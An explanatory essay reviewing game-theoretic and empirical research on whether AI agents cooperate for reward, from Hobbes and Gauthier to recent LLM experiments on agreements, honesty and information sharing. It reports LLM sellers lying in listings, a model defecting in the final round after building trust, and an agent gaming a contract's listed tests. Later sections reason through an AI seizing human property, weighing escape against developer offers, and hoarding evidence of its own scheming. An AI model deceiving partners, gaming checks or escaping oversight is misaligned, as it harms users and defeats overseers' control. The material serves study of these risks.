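They also compared agreements with punishment without prior agreement. At a similarly low cost to the punisher, punishment had to reduce a defector's payoff by about 14 to produce as much cooperation as agreements did. At higher costs, punishment did better because it also applied to the commitment free-riders. But agents can also punish cooperators, whereas only an agent that accepted an agreement can owe compensation under it.

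Later models suggest ways to reduce the burden of the set-up cost. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, one agreement covers several rounds, so an initial cost of 2, for example, comes to 0.4 per round over five rounds. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, an agent first tries to judge what its partner intends and proposes an agreement only if it is unsure.

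*Words are not Wind* (2023) combines joint commitments with reputation. In its model, high levels of cooperation evolved wherever the benefit of receiving help exceeded the combined cost of helping and arranging the commitment, even when agents misperceived 1% of events. With the running table's benefit of 2 and cost of 1, arranging the commitment would have to cost less than 1. All these models follow strategies that spread by imitation, so they show which agreements could survive in a population but not whether a particular AI agent would think to propose one.

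### When each agent makes its own promises

Instead of negotiating, an agent might make a binding promise on its own, such as "I will pay you 2 if you cooperate." Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked whether such promises lead self-interested players to an efficient outcome. They found that promises do not always secure cooperation, even when making them costs nothing, the players know all the payoffs, and a court enforces every payment.

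The main example is a prisoner's dilemma about contributing to something both players use. The first contribution adds 4 to each player's payoff and the second adds 3, but each contributor gives up 5.

| | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Do not contribute** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing is never worse than not contributing, which seems to solve the problem. The payments cancel when both contribute, so each still gets 2. A player that contributes alone gets 1 instead of −1, and one that doesn't contribute when the other does gets 2 instead of 4.

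But player A can do better by changing its promise so that it pays B to contribute alone. Suppose that B still offers A 2 for contributing, and A offers B 1.1 for every contribution that either of them makes. If A doesn't contribute, B gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 by refusing, so B contributes. A then gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9, compared with 1.8 if it also contributed. B could do the same, so each player could get nearly 3 by changing its promise. Mutual contribution yields only 4 in total, which is too little to give both players that much, so promises that sustain it are not an equilibrium.

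Tewolde and colleagues read this result too broadly when they cite it as showing that promises made by one side do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Jackson and Wilkie also give a version in which cooperation can be an equilibrium. In that version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), which develops a similar model, states the result more carefully, saying that efficient outcomes can't be supported in some games.

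With the payoffs in the running table, promises can support cooperation, but only just. An agent that defects and pays its partner to cooperate gets 3, but it must pay slightly more than 1, because its partner could get 1 from mutual defection. That leaves it slightly less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. If a lone defector got 3.1 instead of 3, defecting and paying the partner would leave almost 2.1, and promises could no longer support cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, they fail whenever an agent gains more by defecting on a cooperator than its partner loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too.

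Promises can even make matters worse. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two players have an equilibrium that pays each of them 2, which is the highest total available without payments. But either player could promise the other a small payment to get an outcome worth almost 3 to itself, so the original outcome is no longer an equilibrium when such promises are allowed.

A third party can make promises harder to undo. Suppose A promises to pay B 5 if A defects. B can cancel this by promising to pay the 5 back. But if A also promises 5 to a third party, B would have to pay A 10 to cancel both promises, while receiving only 5. Jackson and Wilkie show that adding somebody with no other role in the game, such as the holder of a deposit, is enough to make cooperation possible in any prisoner's dilemma. They also suggest contracts that forbid further side deals. The contract in the earlier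 calculation depends on such a rule, or on the agents being unable to make other offers.

More recent proposals also change how agents make promises. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) describes an extension by Ellingsen and Paltseva in which players propose contracts that others can sign or reject. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players submit offers to a mediator that can close the negotiation and enforce the payments.

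Agreeing on terms becomes harder as more agents join. With ten agents and two actions each, a contract that sets payments for every combination of actions has to cover 1,024 cases. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) reduces these to 90 sender-receiver pairs by making each payment depend only on its sender and receiver. It also provides a way to learn suitable payments, whereas earlier models required all the agents to know each other's payoffs.

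### What the contract leaves out

These calculations assume that the contract identifies every act of defection. Real contracts are *incomplete*, meaning they don't specify what should happen in every circumstance. Suppose an agreement to clean up a file lists five tests the file must pass. An agent could make the file pass all five and skip the rest of the work. Raising *t* from 1.5 to 15 would not help, because the payment applies only to failures the contract covers.

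A larger fine can make up for random inspections that miss a tenth of the work, but not for a contract that omits a tenth of the possible ways to cheat. A self-interested agent can choose one of the omitted ways and expect to pay nothing. More capable agents may be better at finding gaps in the terms, though they may also help to draft contracts with fewer gaps.

Circumstances can also change after the agents sign. With *t* at 1.5, a lone defector gets 1.5 and a cooperator gets 2. If an outsider then offers an agent an extra 1 for defecting, the agent would get 2.5 after paying the agreed compensation, more than it would get by cooperating. Setting *t* at 10 would protect against larger offers, but an honest agent that failed by accident would then owe 10, and its partner would have more to gain from a false accusation.

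One remedy is to let a third party judge cases that the contract does not mention, but this added discretion creates more opportunity for error or favouritism. Repeated dealings also help, because a partner that notices poor work can stop cooperating in later rounds even if no court would find a breach. Neither remedy helps if nobody notices the poor work.

### Penalising sellers on the evidence of complaints

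The evidence problem is severe in online marketplaces, where a platform often cannot check whether a product is waterproof or organic. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote the sellers' listings. The platform saw only buyers' complaints, never the products' true attributes. Some misled buyers did not complain, and some satisfied buyers complained by mistake.

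Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of what the models added to the listings was false, despite an instruction to be honest. The most effective rewording of that instruction warned that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty, but even then the two models that responded best invented more than 40% of their additions when told to beat their competitors.

The proposed penalty lowers a seller's star rating, which reduces its later sales. If *D* is the complaint rate and *r* is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is

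*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

The platform ignores complaints up to the threshold τ, which Yang and colleagues set at about 7.5%, somewhat above the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake. It penalises only the excess, and *c* sets the overall severity. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations, because buyers scrutinise them less and the same false claim therefore draws fewer complaints. With λ at about 3.6, the platform penalises the most trusted seller 4.6 times as heavily as the least trusted one for a complaint above the threshold.

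The threshold let honest sellers keep all of their sales in the simulation, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under three standard reputation rules. The new penalty also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

However, the penalty alone barely changed how much the models lied. Lying fell only after Yang and colleagues added a note to the seller's prompt whenever its reputation had dropped. In the note, they told the seller that its reputation and sales had fallen because of whatever it had changed in its last listing, and that it should reverse that change. When this lesson stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the share of false additions fell by about 0.6 for the two models that lied most, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the other two. Without that lasting reminder, sellers started lying again once their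 ratings had recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the note never mentions honesty and sellers that faced no penalty continued to lie. A control note of similar length, which asked sellers to review their general approach, had almost no effect. But the control note did not tell sellers to reverse anything, so some of the improvement could have come from following an instruction. Yang and colleagues did not test the real note on sellers whose reputations were safe. The comparison of penalties does not rule this explanation out either, because sellers received the real note under every policy that could lower their ratings.

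The threshold also lets a seller cheat by lying just enough to stay below it. The models lied far too much when Yang and colleagues told them to do this, and lost their reputations. A perfectly calculating seller would get away with misleading about 2% of buyers under the standard settings, and 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common. The penalty fails when misled buyers are hardly more likely to complain than satisfied ones, and the inspector's fines had the same limit. The study leaves the problem of colluding sellers for later work, along with tests in a real marketplace.

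The weak effect of the penalty alone points to an assumption behind fines and contracts, that agents change their behaviour when their payoffs change. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with five models in a game where six players contribute to a shared pool and may lose their savings if it falls short of a target. Contributing nothing is best for the group when the risk of loss is below one half, and contributing an equal share of the target is best when the risk is above it. Four of the models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Several identified the better option when asked separately, but kept contributing about the same amount.

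The standard prompt in that game never stated the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final cash payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. An operator that calculates that it needs a fine of 4 should therefore also check that its agents respond to the fine.

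## The view that an agent paid to cooperate cannot be trusted once cheating pays

By-products, repeated dealings, auctions and fines all produce cooperation by giving it a higher payoff than cheating. A sceptic can accept this and still object that if payoff is an agent's only reason to cooperate, the agent will stop as soon as cheating has the higher payoff, and nobody can rule that out in every future situation.

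In the repeated game, an agent that defects on a cooperative partner gains 1 immediately. If the partner finds out and stops cooperating, the agent loses 1 in every later round, which comes to 4 on average when the chance of another round is 0.8. The agent therefore does better by defecting whenever the chance that its partner finds out is below 1/4. If an unusual opportunity raises the immediate gain to 5, the agent does better by defecting even when its partner is certain to find out.

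A good record is weak evidence that an agent will keep cooperating when it could gain more by cheating. An agent that has kept a thousand small agreements may have done so only because keeping each one was in its interest. An agent with some deeper reason to cooperate would have the same record, so a partner can learn very little from the record about which kind of agent it is dealing with.

### Hobbes's Foole

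Thomas Hobbes took up this problem in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), where he argues with an imaginary opponent he calls the Foole. The Foole agrees that people make covenants and that breaking one is unjust. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since everyone has reason to pursue their own good, especially when the gain would leave the cheat safe from other people's blame and power. One example is an heir who kills the king to take the throne.

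Hobbes thinks promises bind no one if neither side has done its part and no power exists to enforce them. He therefore limits the dispute to cases where a power can enforce the promises or the other side has already done its part. In the running table, the second case is an agent whose partner has already cooperated. The agent gets 2 if it keeps the agreement and 3 if it breaks it.

Hobbes gives two reasons for keeping an agreement. First, people should judge a choice by what the chooser could foresee, so a cheat who happened to get away with it may still have chosen badly. Second, nobody can survive alone in a state of war, and anyone who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in a society only through "the errors of other men", which he cannot count on.

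The second reason works best against a Foole who announces his policy. One who keeps it secret may have good grounds to expect others to make mistakes. If he gains 1 by breaking an agreement and has a 10% chance of being discovered and losing 4, his expected loss is only 0.4. Hobbes's argument works only if the loss is much larger. If being cast out means losing 100, the expected loss is 10, and breaking the agreement is foolish. A loss that large may be realistic for someone who would die without allies, but it is less so for a software agent that can find new partners or start again under a new name.

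Hobbes also distinguishes just actions from just people. Someone who avoids wrongdoing out of fear is guiltless, but not just, because "his will is not framed by the justice, but by the apparent benefit". A just person, he writes, thinks it beneath him to owe his contentment to fraud or broken promises. This is close to a *disposition*, a settled tendency to cooperate without calculating the gain each time. Hobbes thought this quality rare, and he relied mainly on a sovereign who punishes.

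### Gauthier's disposition to cooperate

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that a self-interested agent has reason to acquire a disposition to cooperate even when it could gain more by cheating. He contrasts two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what gives it the highest payoff. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with partners it believes share its disposition, even when it could get more by defecting, and defects on everybody else. It also insists on fair terms, so it would reject most of the lopsided arrangements that repeated play can sustain.

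He argues that other agents will cooperate only with those they can trust, so being trustworthy gives an agent opportunities that a straightforward maximiser misses. Whether these opportunities outweigh the disadvantages of being trustworthy depends on how well agents recognise each other.

Suppose agents meet in random pairs and play the running game once. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers (here it is not a direct return). Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability *p* and then get 2 each. Otherwise, they both defect and get 1 each. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability *q*, and then gets 3 while its partner gets 0. In all other cases, both agents get 1.

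A constrained maximiser starts from 1, gains 1 when it finds a partner like itself, and loses 1 when a straightforward maximiser fools it. It expects

1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1 and gains 2 when it fools a constrained one. It expects

1 + 2*rq*.

The disposition therefore pays when *rp* is greater than 2*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

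When half the agents have the disposition, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. The table shows the payoffs when *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4.

| Share with the disposition | Ratio needed | Constrained maximiser expects | Straightforward maximiser expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| One third | 4 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Half | 3 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
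| 90% | 2.1 | 1.70 | 1.36 |

The ratio needed stays above 2 while any straightforward maximisers remain, because fooling a partner gains twice as much as cooperating. It rises steeply when the trustworthy disposition is rare. With these chances of recognition, agents who adopt that disposition do worse than the others until they make up a third of the population. The choice between dispositions therefore resembles a stag hunt, in that an agent benefits from being trustworthy only if enough others are trustworthy too.

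Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) refines the argument by allowing for accidents, in which one constrained maximiser cooperates while the other fails to recognise it and defects. With the payoffs in the running table, one agent then gets 3 and the other 0. Their average of 1.5 is halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so these accidents make no difference on average if each agent recognises the other independently with probability *p*.

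Franssen's main criticism is harder to answer. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning holds only for a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers, where the actor can treat *r* as fixed. If everybody is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what the others choose, and each of them faces the same uncertainty. In a population of straightforward maximisers, nobody gains by being the first to change.

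### When it pays to look trustworthy

The Foole can reply to Gauthier that an agent should acquire the reputation of a constrained maximiser without the disposition. Suppose a straightforward maximiser learns to imitate a constrained one perfectly, so that *q* rises to equal *p*. With *p* at 0.8 and half the agents constrained, the imitator expects a payoff of 1.8 and a genuine constrained maximiser expects 1. The imitator's advantage is *p*, whatever the share *r* of constrained agents. So the better agents are at recognising trustworthy partners by their outward signs, the more an imitator gains by copying those signs.

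Gauthier's argument therefore works only if agents' dispositions are hard to fake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people are at least "translucent", because others can often predict what they will do. It adds that firms or countries may be more transparent because they sometimes have to deliberate in public. A computer program could be even more transparent if other programs can read its code.

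The philosopher Peter Danielson built programs that could read and run each other before choosing. If one program tries to match its partner's choice and the other tries to do the opposite, they may simulate each other forever without choosing. Danielson nevertheless wrote an approximation of a constrained maximiser that cooperates with its own copies and with unconditional cooperators, and defects on unconditional defectors.

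A second program of his, the *reciprocal cooperator*, did better. It cooperates only when its partner would cooperate in return but would otherwise defect. It does as well as the constrained maximiser against its own copies, constrained maximisers and unconditional defectors. But it defects against unconditional cooperators, getting 3 from them instead of the constrained maximiser's 2. So even when agents are perfectly readable, a self-interested agent does better to cooperate only with partners that would otherwise defect, and to cheat those that would cooperate anyway.

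Acquiring a disposition is also a separate step from acting on it. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument that both steps are rational. It is first rational to become disposed to act morally towards those similarly disposed, because this brings the highest payoff one can realistically get. Once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics reject the second step. Once the partner has cooperated, the agent has already received the benefit of being trusted, and a self-interested agent that reconsiders its choice will cheat to get 3 instead of 2.

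For an artificial agent, this may matter less. A developer does not have to convince an agent that keeping its word is rational if training can make it keep its word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats conditional strategies as more convincing when they are designed into agents than when a player forms them as intentions during a game. But partners are then relying on the developer's choice of training and on that training having worked, rather than on the agent's self-interest, which explains at most why the developer thought the training worthwhile.

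### Giving language models a cooperative disposition

Prompting is the easiest way to try. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) gave GPT models role descriptions meant to make them altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish, and compared them with a control group in two games. In the first, a dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give away and the recipient has no say. The second was a repeated prisoner's dilemma against four kinds of opponent: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that played tit for tat starting with cooperation, and one that played tit for tat starting with defection.

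This design separates generosity from reciprocity, because a model that gives in the dictator game gets nothing back. It also rests on the observation that a model's output depends heavily on its initial prompt, so judging how cooperative the model is requires trying many prompts. Whoever writes the prompt controls the disposition it produces, and can reverse that disposition with one sentence.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on selected examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o into two agents. The examples for the "rational" agent came from a utility function that counted only its own payoff, and those for the "moral" agent came from one with a morality parameter, κ, of 0.5. In such functions, κ is usually the weight an agent gives to the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice.

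A relatively small set of examples greatly shifted the agents' estimated preferences, although both agents sometimes acted inconsistently with their stated beliefs. The paper acknowledges that using so few examples, and such similar ones, may have introduced biases. Whether a "moral" agent cooperates also depends on the value of κ. In the running table, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever its partner does, and mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 more than mutual defection. At κ = 0.5, these two considerations cancel out and the agent is indifferent. It would cooperate at 0.6 and defect at 0.4.

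Users call either version the same way they call ordinary GPT-4o. An agent that interacts with one of these models has no outward sign of which one it is facing, but Gauthier's condition requires the agent to be able to tell.

Reinforcement learning can make cooperative models less cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, started with language models that tended to cooperate. Standard reinforcement learning in social dilemmas made them opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced models. Independent learners show the same drift towards defection in simpler experiments.

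Piche and colleagues then fine-tuned models with Advantage Alignment, a method that, like LOLA, accounts for how the other agent learns. Across three two-player dilemmas, the resulting agents achieved higher joint payoffs and still resisted exploitation by greedy partners. In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, agents must talk to each other to do well. These agents are close to what Gauthier wanted because they cooperate without being easy to exploit. But they learned to cooperate because it raised their payoffs in training, so the result does not show what they would do where cheating is safe.

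### Testing whether the disposition is real

The last round of a game of known length is a simple test for a Foole, because defecting then can't bring retaliation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran this test as part of a study of 25 models and 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso told the models in the prompt that there would be ten rounds. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got 0.

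| Model | Cooperation early in the game | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% in round 1 | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% up to round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved as the Foole would. In its written reasoning, it mentioned trust and reputation up to round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect". Someone who watched only the first nine rounds might have taken it for a reliable partner. People usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games, so the Claude model cooperated well above the human rate.

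Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for the Claude models, something they pursue for its own sake, but concedes that they may instead be disinclined to reason backwards from the last round. A model that values cooperation should keep cooperating as it becomes more capable, while one that overlooks an opportunity to cheat may later notice it. Even the most cooperative models defected in more than two in five final rounds.

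An agent that seems disposed to cooperate may also just be responding to a word. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of a prisoner's dilemma for four models while keeping its structure the same. When the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated 100% or nearly 100% of the time, whatever the payoffs and even when the prompt stated the equilibrium. All four models switched to an erratic mixture of both options when they were called "Circle" and "Square".

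This can't explain Affonso's results, because he gave the options arbitrary letters. But it does show that a high cooperation rate may mean little, since an agent that cooperates because of a label may not cooperate when the same dilemma appears as a decision about deleting a file or sharing a customer list.

### How users and competition can remove the disposition

Even a genuine disposition to cooperate lasts only as long as people choose to keep it. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Users could not have learned about these changes from announcements or capability scores.

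Affonso's figures imply that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see cooperation fall by a factor of eight, from about 50% to 6.3%, and defection rise from about 50% to 94%. They don't support his claim that the new model would defect 33 times as often. His practical warning still stands, since a partner that relied on the older model would find the newer one almost always defecting.

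Developers may cause such changes without intending to. *CoopShift* (2026) compared models at successive stages of *post-training*, the work that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions and satisfies human preferences. When models could see forty past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell, on average across six games, by about 8 percentage points in models fine-tuned on examples and by about 11 points in those that had gone through the later alignment stage. The argument from repeated dealings depends on the opposite effect.

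People can deliberately remove an agent's disposition to cooperate. An agent that cooperates in a single encounter earns its user 2 when cheating would have earned 3, and the user may be able to change that with a new instruction. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines companies giving their agents goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company might change this to "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught, so it tends to perform better, and competitors copy it.

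The altered instruction describes Hobbes's Foole. On this account, agents don't have to reach the Foole's position by reasoning, because selection favours those that already hold it. Hendrycks adds that careful developers can't solve the problem alone, since others may build less altruistic agents that outcompete theirs.

The argument assumes that partners, customers and courts penalise the less constrained agents too little to cancel their advantage. Gauthier's calculation leads to the opposite conclusion if they can tell trustworthy agents from the less constrained ones, because the trustworthy agents then get offers that the others don't. Both sides can therefore agree that selection will shape AI agents but disagree about its direction. To settle the disagreement, they need to know how often agents that cheat when it seems safe get caught.

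### When one side no longer needs the other

So far the agents have been equals, but much of the worry about agents that cooperate for reward concerns an AI that becomes far more capable than the people it deals with. Hendrycks argues that reciprocity with humans makes sense for AIs only while humans can benefit them. People often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, because ravens have little to offer in return. AIs could go on cooperating among themselves and leave humans out.

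The repeated game makes the claim precise. Suppose a helpful act costs the AI *c* and the human's help in return is worth *b* to it. The AI gains by continuing to cooperate if the chance of another round, δ, satisfies

δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

With the running table's cost of 1 and benefit of 2, δ must be at least 1/2. If the human's help is worth only 1.25, the minimum rises to 0.8. If it is worth less than 1, no prospect of future dealings is enough to sustain cooperation.

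However, greater capability may also reduce the effort of helping, so it doesn't by itself settle whether an AI will cooperate. If solving a person's problem takes the AI effort worth 0.01 and the person's help is worth 0.1, a δ of 0.1 is enough. Economists make a similar point about comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or carry out 10 inspections in an hour, and a person can do only one of either. The AI gives up 10 reports for each inspection it does itself. If it gives the person 5 reports for an inspection instead, both gain, although the AI is better at both tasks.

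This answers the claim that a far more capable AI would gain nothing from trade, but trade also has to be worth more to the AI than taking. At a cost of 0.01, a benefit of 0.1 and a δ of 0.9, cooperation is worth 0.9 to the AI over the whole relationship. If it could seize human property worth 5, it would do better to try whenever its chance of success was above 18%, assuming it would lose only the trade if it failed. The optimistic argument therefore depends on seizure being difficult, risky or expensive. Hendrycks has to assume that human help will become worth less than what the AI gives up to earn it, or that taking will become easy.

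A promise to share doesn't solve this problem. Suppose people control whether a powerful AI is released, and the AI promises them half of everything it later acquires. If it keeps the promise, it gets half, and if it breaks the promise, it gets everything. The AI therefore gains by being a promise-keeper only if people are more than twice as likely to release a promise-keeper as a promise-breaker. Gauthier's condition reduces to this in the limit where everyone else has the cooperative disposition. If people only estimate that half of such AIs are honest and decide on that basis, they release both kinds equally often, and the AI gains nothing by being honest.

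Sceptics of such bargains add that people who understood an AI well enough to tell whether it would keep its side could probably build one that helps them without being paid. Their objection assumes that humans cannot read an AI's intentions that well. The objection is much weaker if the AI still depends on people after its release, because people can then respond to what it does.

### Legal rights and deals with AIs

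Some people accept that AIs may cooperate only for pay and propose to pay them. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) that an AI the law treats as property can pursue a goal of its own only by gaining power against the will of those in charge. He argues that if the AI could own property and make contracts, as corporations do, it would have something to gain from peaceful dealings and something to lose by ending them.

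Such rights raise the value of trade relative to seizure in the calculation above. They work only if the AI wants things that property can buy and expects courts to protect its claims against humans. The AI must also be capable enough to make trouble but not so capable that it is sure to win, since an AI that could take everything would not need a court. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks rights would make deals easier to enforce over time but are not strictly necessary.

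A more limited proposal is to offer an AI a specific reward for a specific act. A developer might offer money or computing time to a model that reveals evidence of its own misbehaviour, reports other copies, or works at full ability instead of hiding what it can do. Whether the model accepts depends on its alternatives and on how likely it thinks the developer is to pay. Suppose a plan to escape is worth 100 to the model and has a 2% chance of success, so its expected value is 2. If the model thinks the developer is 80% likely to honour an offer of 5, the offer is worth 4 and the model accepts. If the plan's chance of success rises to 10%, the offer must rise to more than 12.5. If the chance of success stays at 2% but the model thinks the developer is only 30% likely to pay, the original offer is worth 1.5 and the model refuses.

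Trust is a serious problem because researchers routinely deceive models to test them. Pan expects AIs to be wary of deals, since developers have an obvious reason to trick them into revealing misbehaviour. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, has proposed that AI companies adopt formal honesty policies. A company would attach an "honest" tag to real situations, including real offers, and compensate models it had deceived in safety tests. The tag is credible only if the company never uses it falsely, so the policy would rule out some useful tests.

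There is little evidence yet that payment changes what models do. Transformer describes an experiment on an older model, Claude 3 Opus, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They let the model object to tasks it did not want to do, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the money. But the donation changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objection to Fish. A way to object may therefore be enough, without payment, to keep some models from planning escape or hidden sabotage, or the model may have been acting out what it had learned about fair treatment.

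It is also unclear with whom a developer would be making a deal. The developer might reach an agreement in a single conversation, while thousands of other copies of the model know nothing about it and may not consider themselves bound. Rewards can also create bad incentives. If a developer pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. A model that confesses may also lose more than it gains, because the developer is likely to retrain it or keep it out of use. Salib points out that such a model would be excluded from the cooperative future the deal was supposed to offer.

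Pan thinks none of this depends on whether AIs have experiences. A deal requires only that an AI's behaviour responds to what people offer. But this also limits what a deal can achieve, because an AI that responds to a developer's offer of 5 may respond to someone else's offer of 6.

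## Whether AI agents help when helping costs them nothing

An agent that cooperates only for its own gain has no reason either to help or to refuse when helping leaves it no better or worse off. The direct return *r* then equals 1, and many favours between AI agents come close to this. Forwarding a document takes the sender almost no effort and may save the recipient a lot of work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether language models do such favours.

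### An experiment in which sharing is free

In the experiment, ten copies of one model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces, most of which other agents hold. An agent that has all four can submit the task, earn $10,000 and receive a new task.

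The agents take turns in a random order each round. On its turn, an agent can send as many messages and pieces as it likes for free, and it keeps a copy of everything it sends. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can also send false values, which halve what the recipient earns from the task and cost the sender nothing.

Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximise the company's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others in doing so. Sending a piece raises an agent's payoff if that payoff is the goal in its instructions, and leaves it unchanged if the payoff is the agent's own revenue. Either way, an agent gains nothing directly by refusing a request, though it might refuse because it wants to out-earn the others or hopes to get something in exchange.

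The researchers wrote a simple program to find the highest output they could expect. It requests every missing piece, sends whatever others ask for and submits each task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds under this policy, one to gather the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The program averaged 204, slightly more because agents need fewer requests as the pieces spread.

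The language models fell short of this ceiling by very different amounts. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 161 tasks on average, or 79% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17%), and GPT-4.1-mini completed 12 (6%). The smaller and weaker o3-mini completed 103, three times as many as o3.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. Across the eight models, the correlation between completed tasks and ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, was 0.16. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong positive or negative relationship remains possible. The number of completed tasks also depends on how well the agents ask for information and submit their work, not just on how readily they share.

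### Separating unwillingness from incompetence

To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, and the agents decided whether to send it. Poor results in this version suggest that agents are not sharing. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks. Poor results there suggest that agents cannot manage their own tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

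| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 both did badly at baseline, but for opposite reasons. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily once the system made requests automatically for every agent, so its main weakness was in asking. o3 nearly reached the ceiling when replies were guaranteed, so it understood the work, but automatic requests did not help it. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both versions. At baseline, it answered 77% of requests but submitted only 11% of the tasks it had the pieces for.

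Automatic replies remove any reluctance to share, but they also remove the work of reading requests and answering them in the required format, so their effect may not come from removing reluctance alone. With automatic requests, agents still have to submit their own tasks, and o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks it could have. Unwillingness to help others can't explain this, because submitting a task earns the agent money. With automatic replies, o3 submitted all of its ready tasks, so dealing with other agents' requests may have distracted it from its own work.

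### The odd case of o3-mini

Yadav and colleagues classify o3-mini as a model that fails to cooperate, but at baseline it answered 95% of requests. Automatic requests should have helped it, but its output fell from 103 tasks to 35.

When requests were automatic, o3-mini answered 76.5% of them and submitted 60.7% of its ready tasks. These failures compound because each task needs four pieces. If each piece arrives with a probability of 0.765, all four arrive about 34% of the time, and submitting 60.7% of those tasks completes about 21% of all tasks, close to the 17% that o3-mini achieved. The estimate is crude, since an agent may already hold a piece or get it in a later round, but it shows that output can fall sharply even when agents answer most requests.

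Overload explains the drop in submissions better than unwillingness does. Based on messages per task, the agents exchanged about 800 messages per run with automatic requests and about 450 at baseline. Withholding also hardly ever came up in o3-mini's written reasoning, although the runs Yadav and colleagues searched averaged only 27 completed tasks.

o3-mini may not have become less responsive. When Yadav and colleagues compare game lengths, they report a response rate of 70.5% for what appear to be the same baseline runs, with the same average of 102.8 tasks. If that is the right figure to compare, o3-mini answered a slightly larger share of requests when the system made them.

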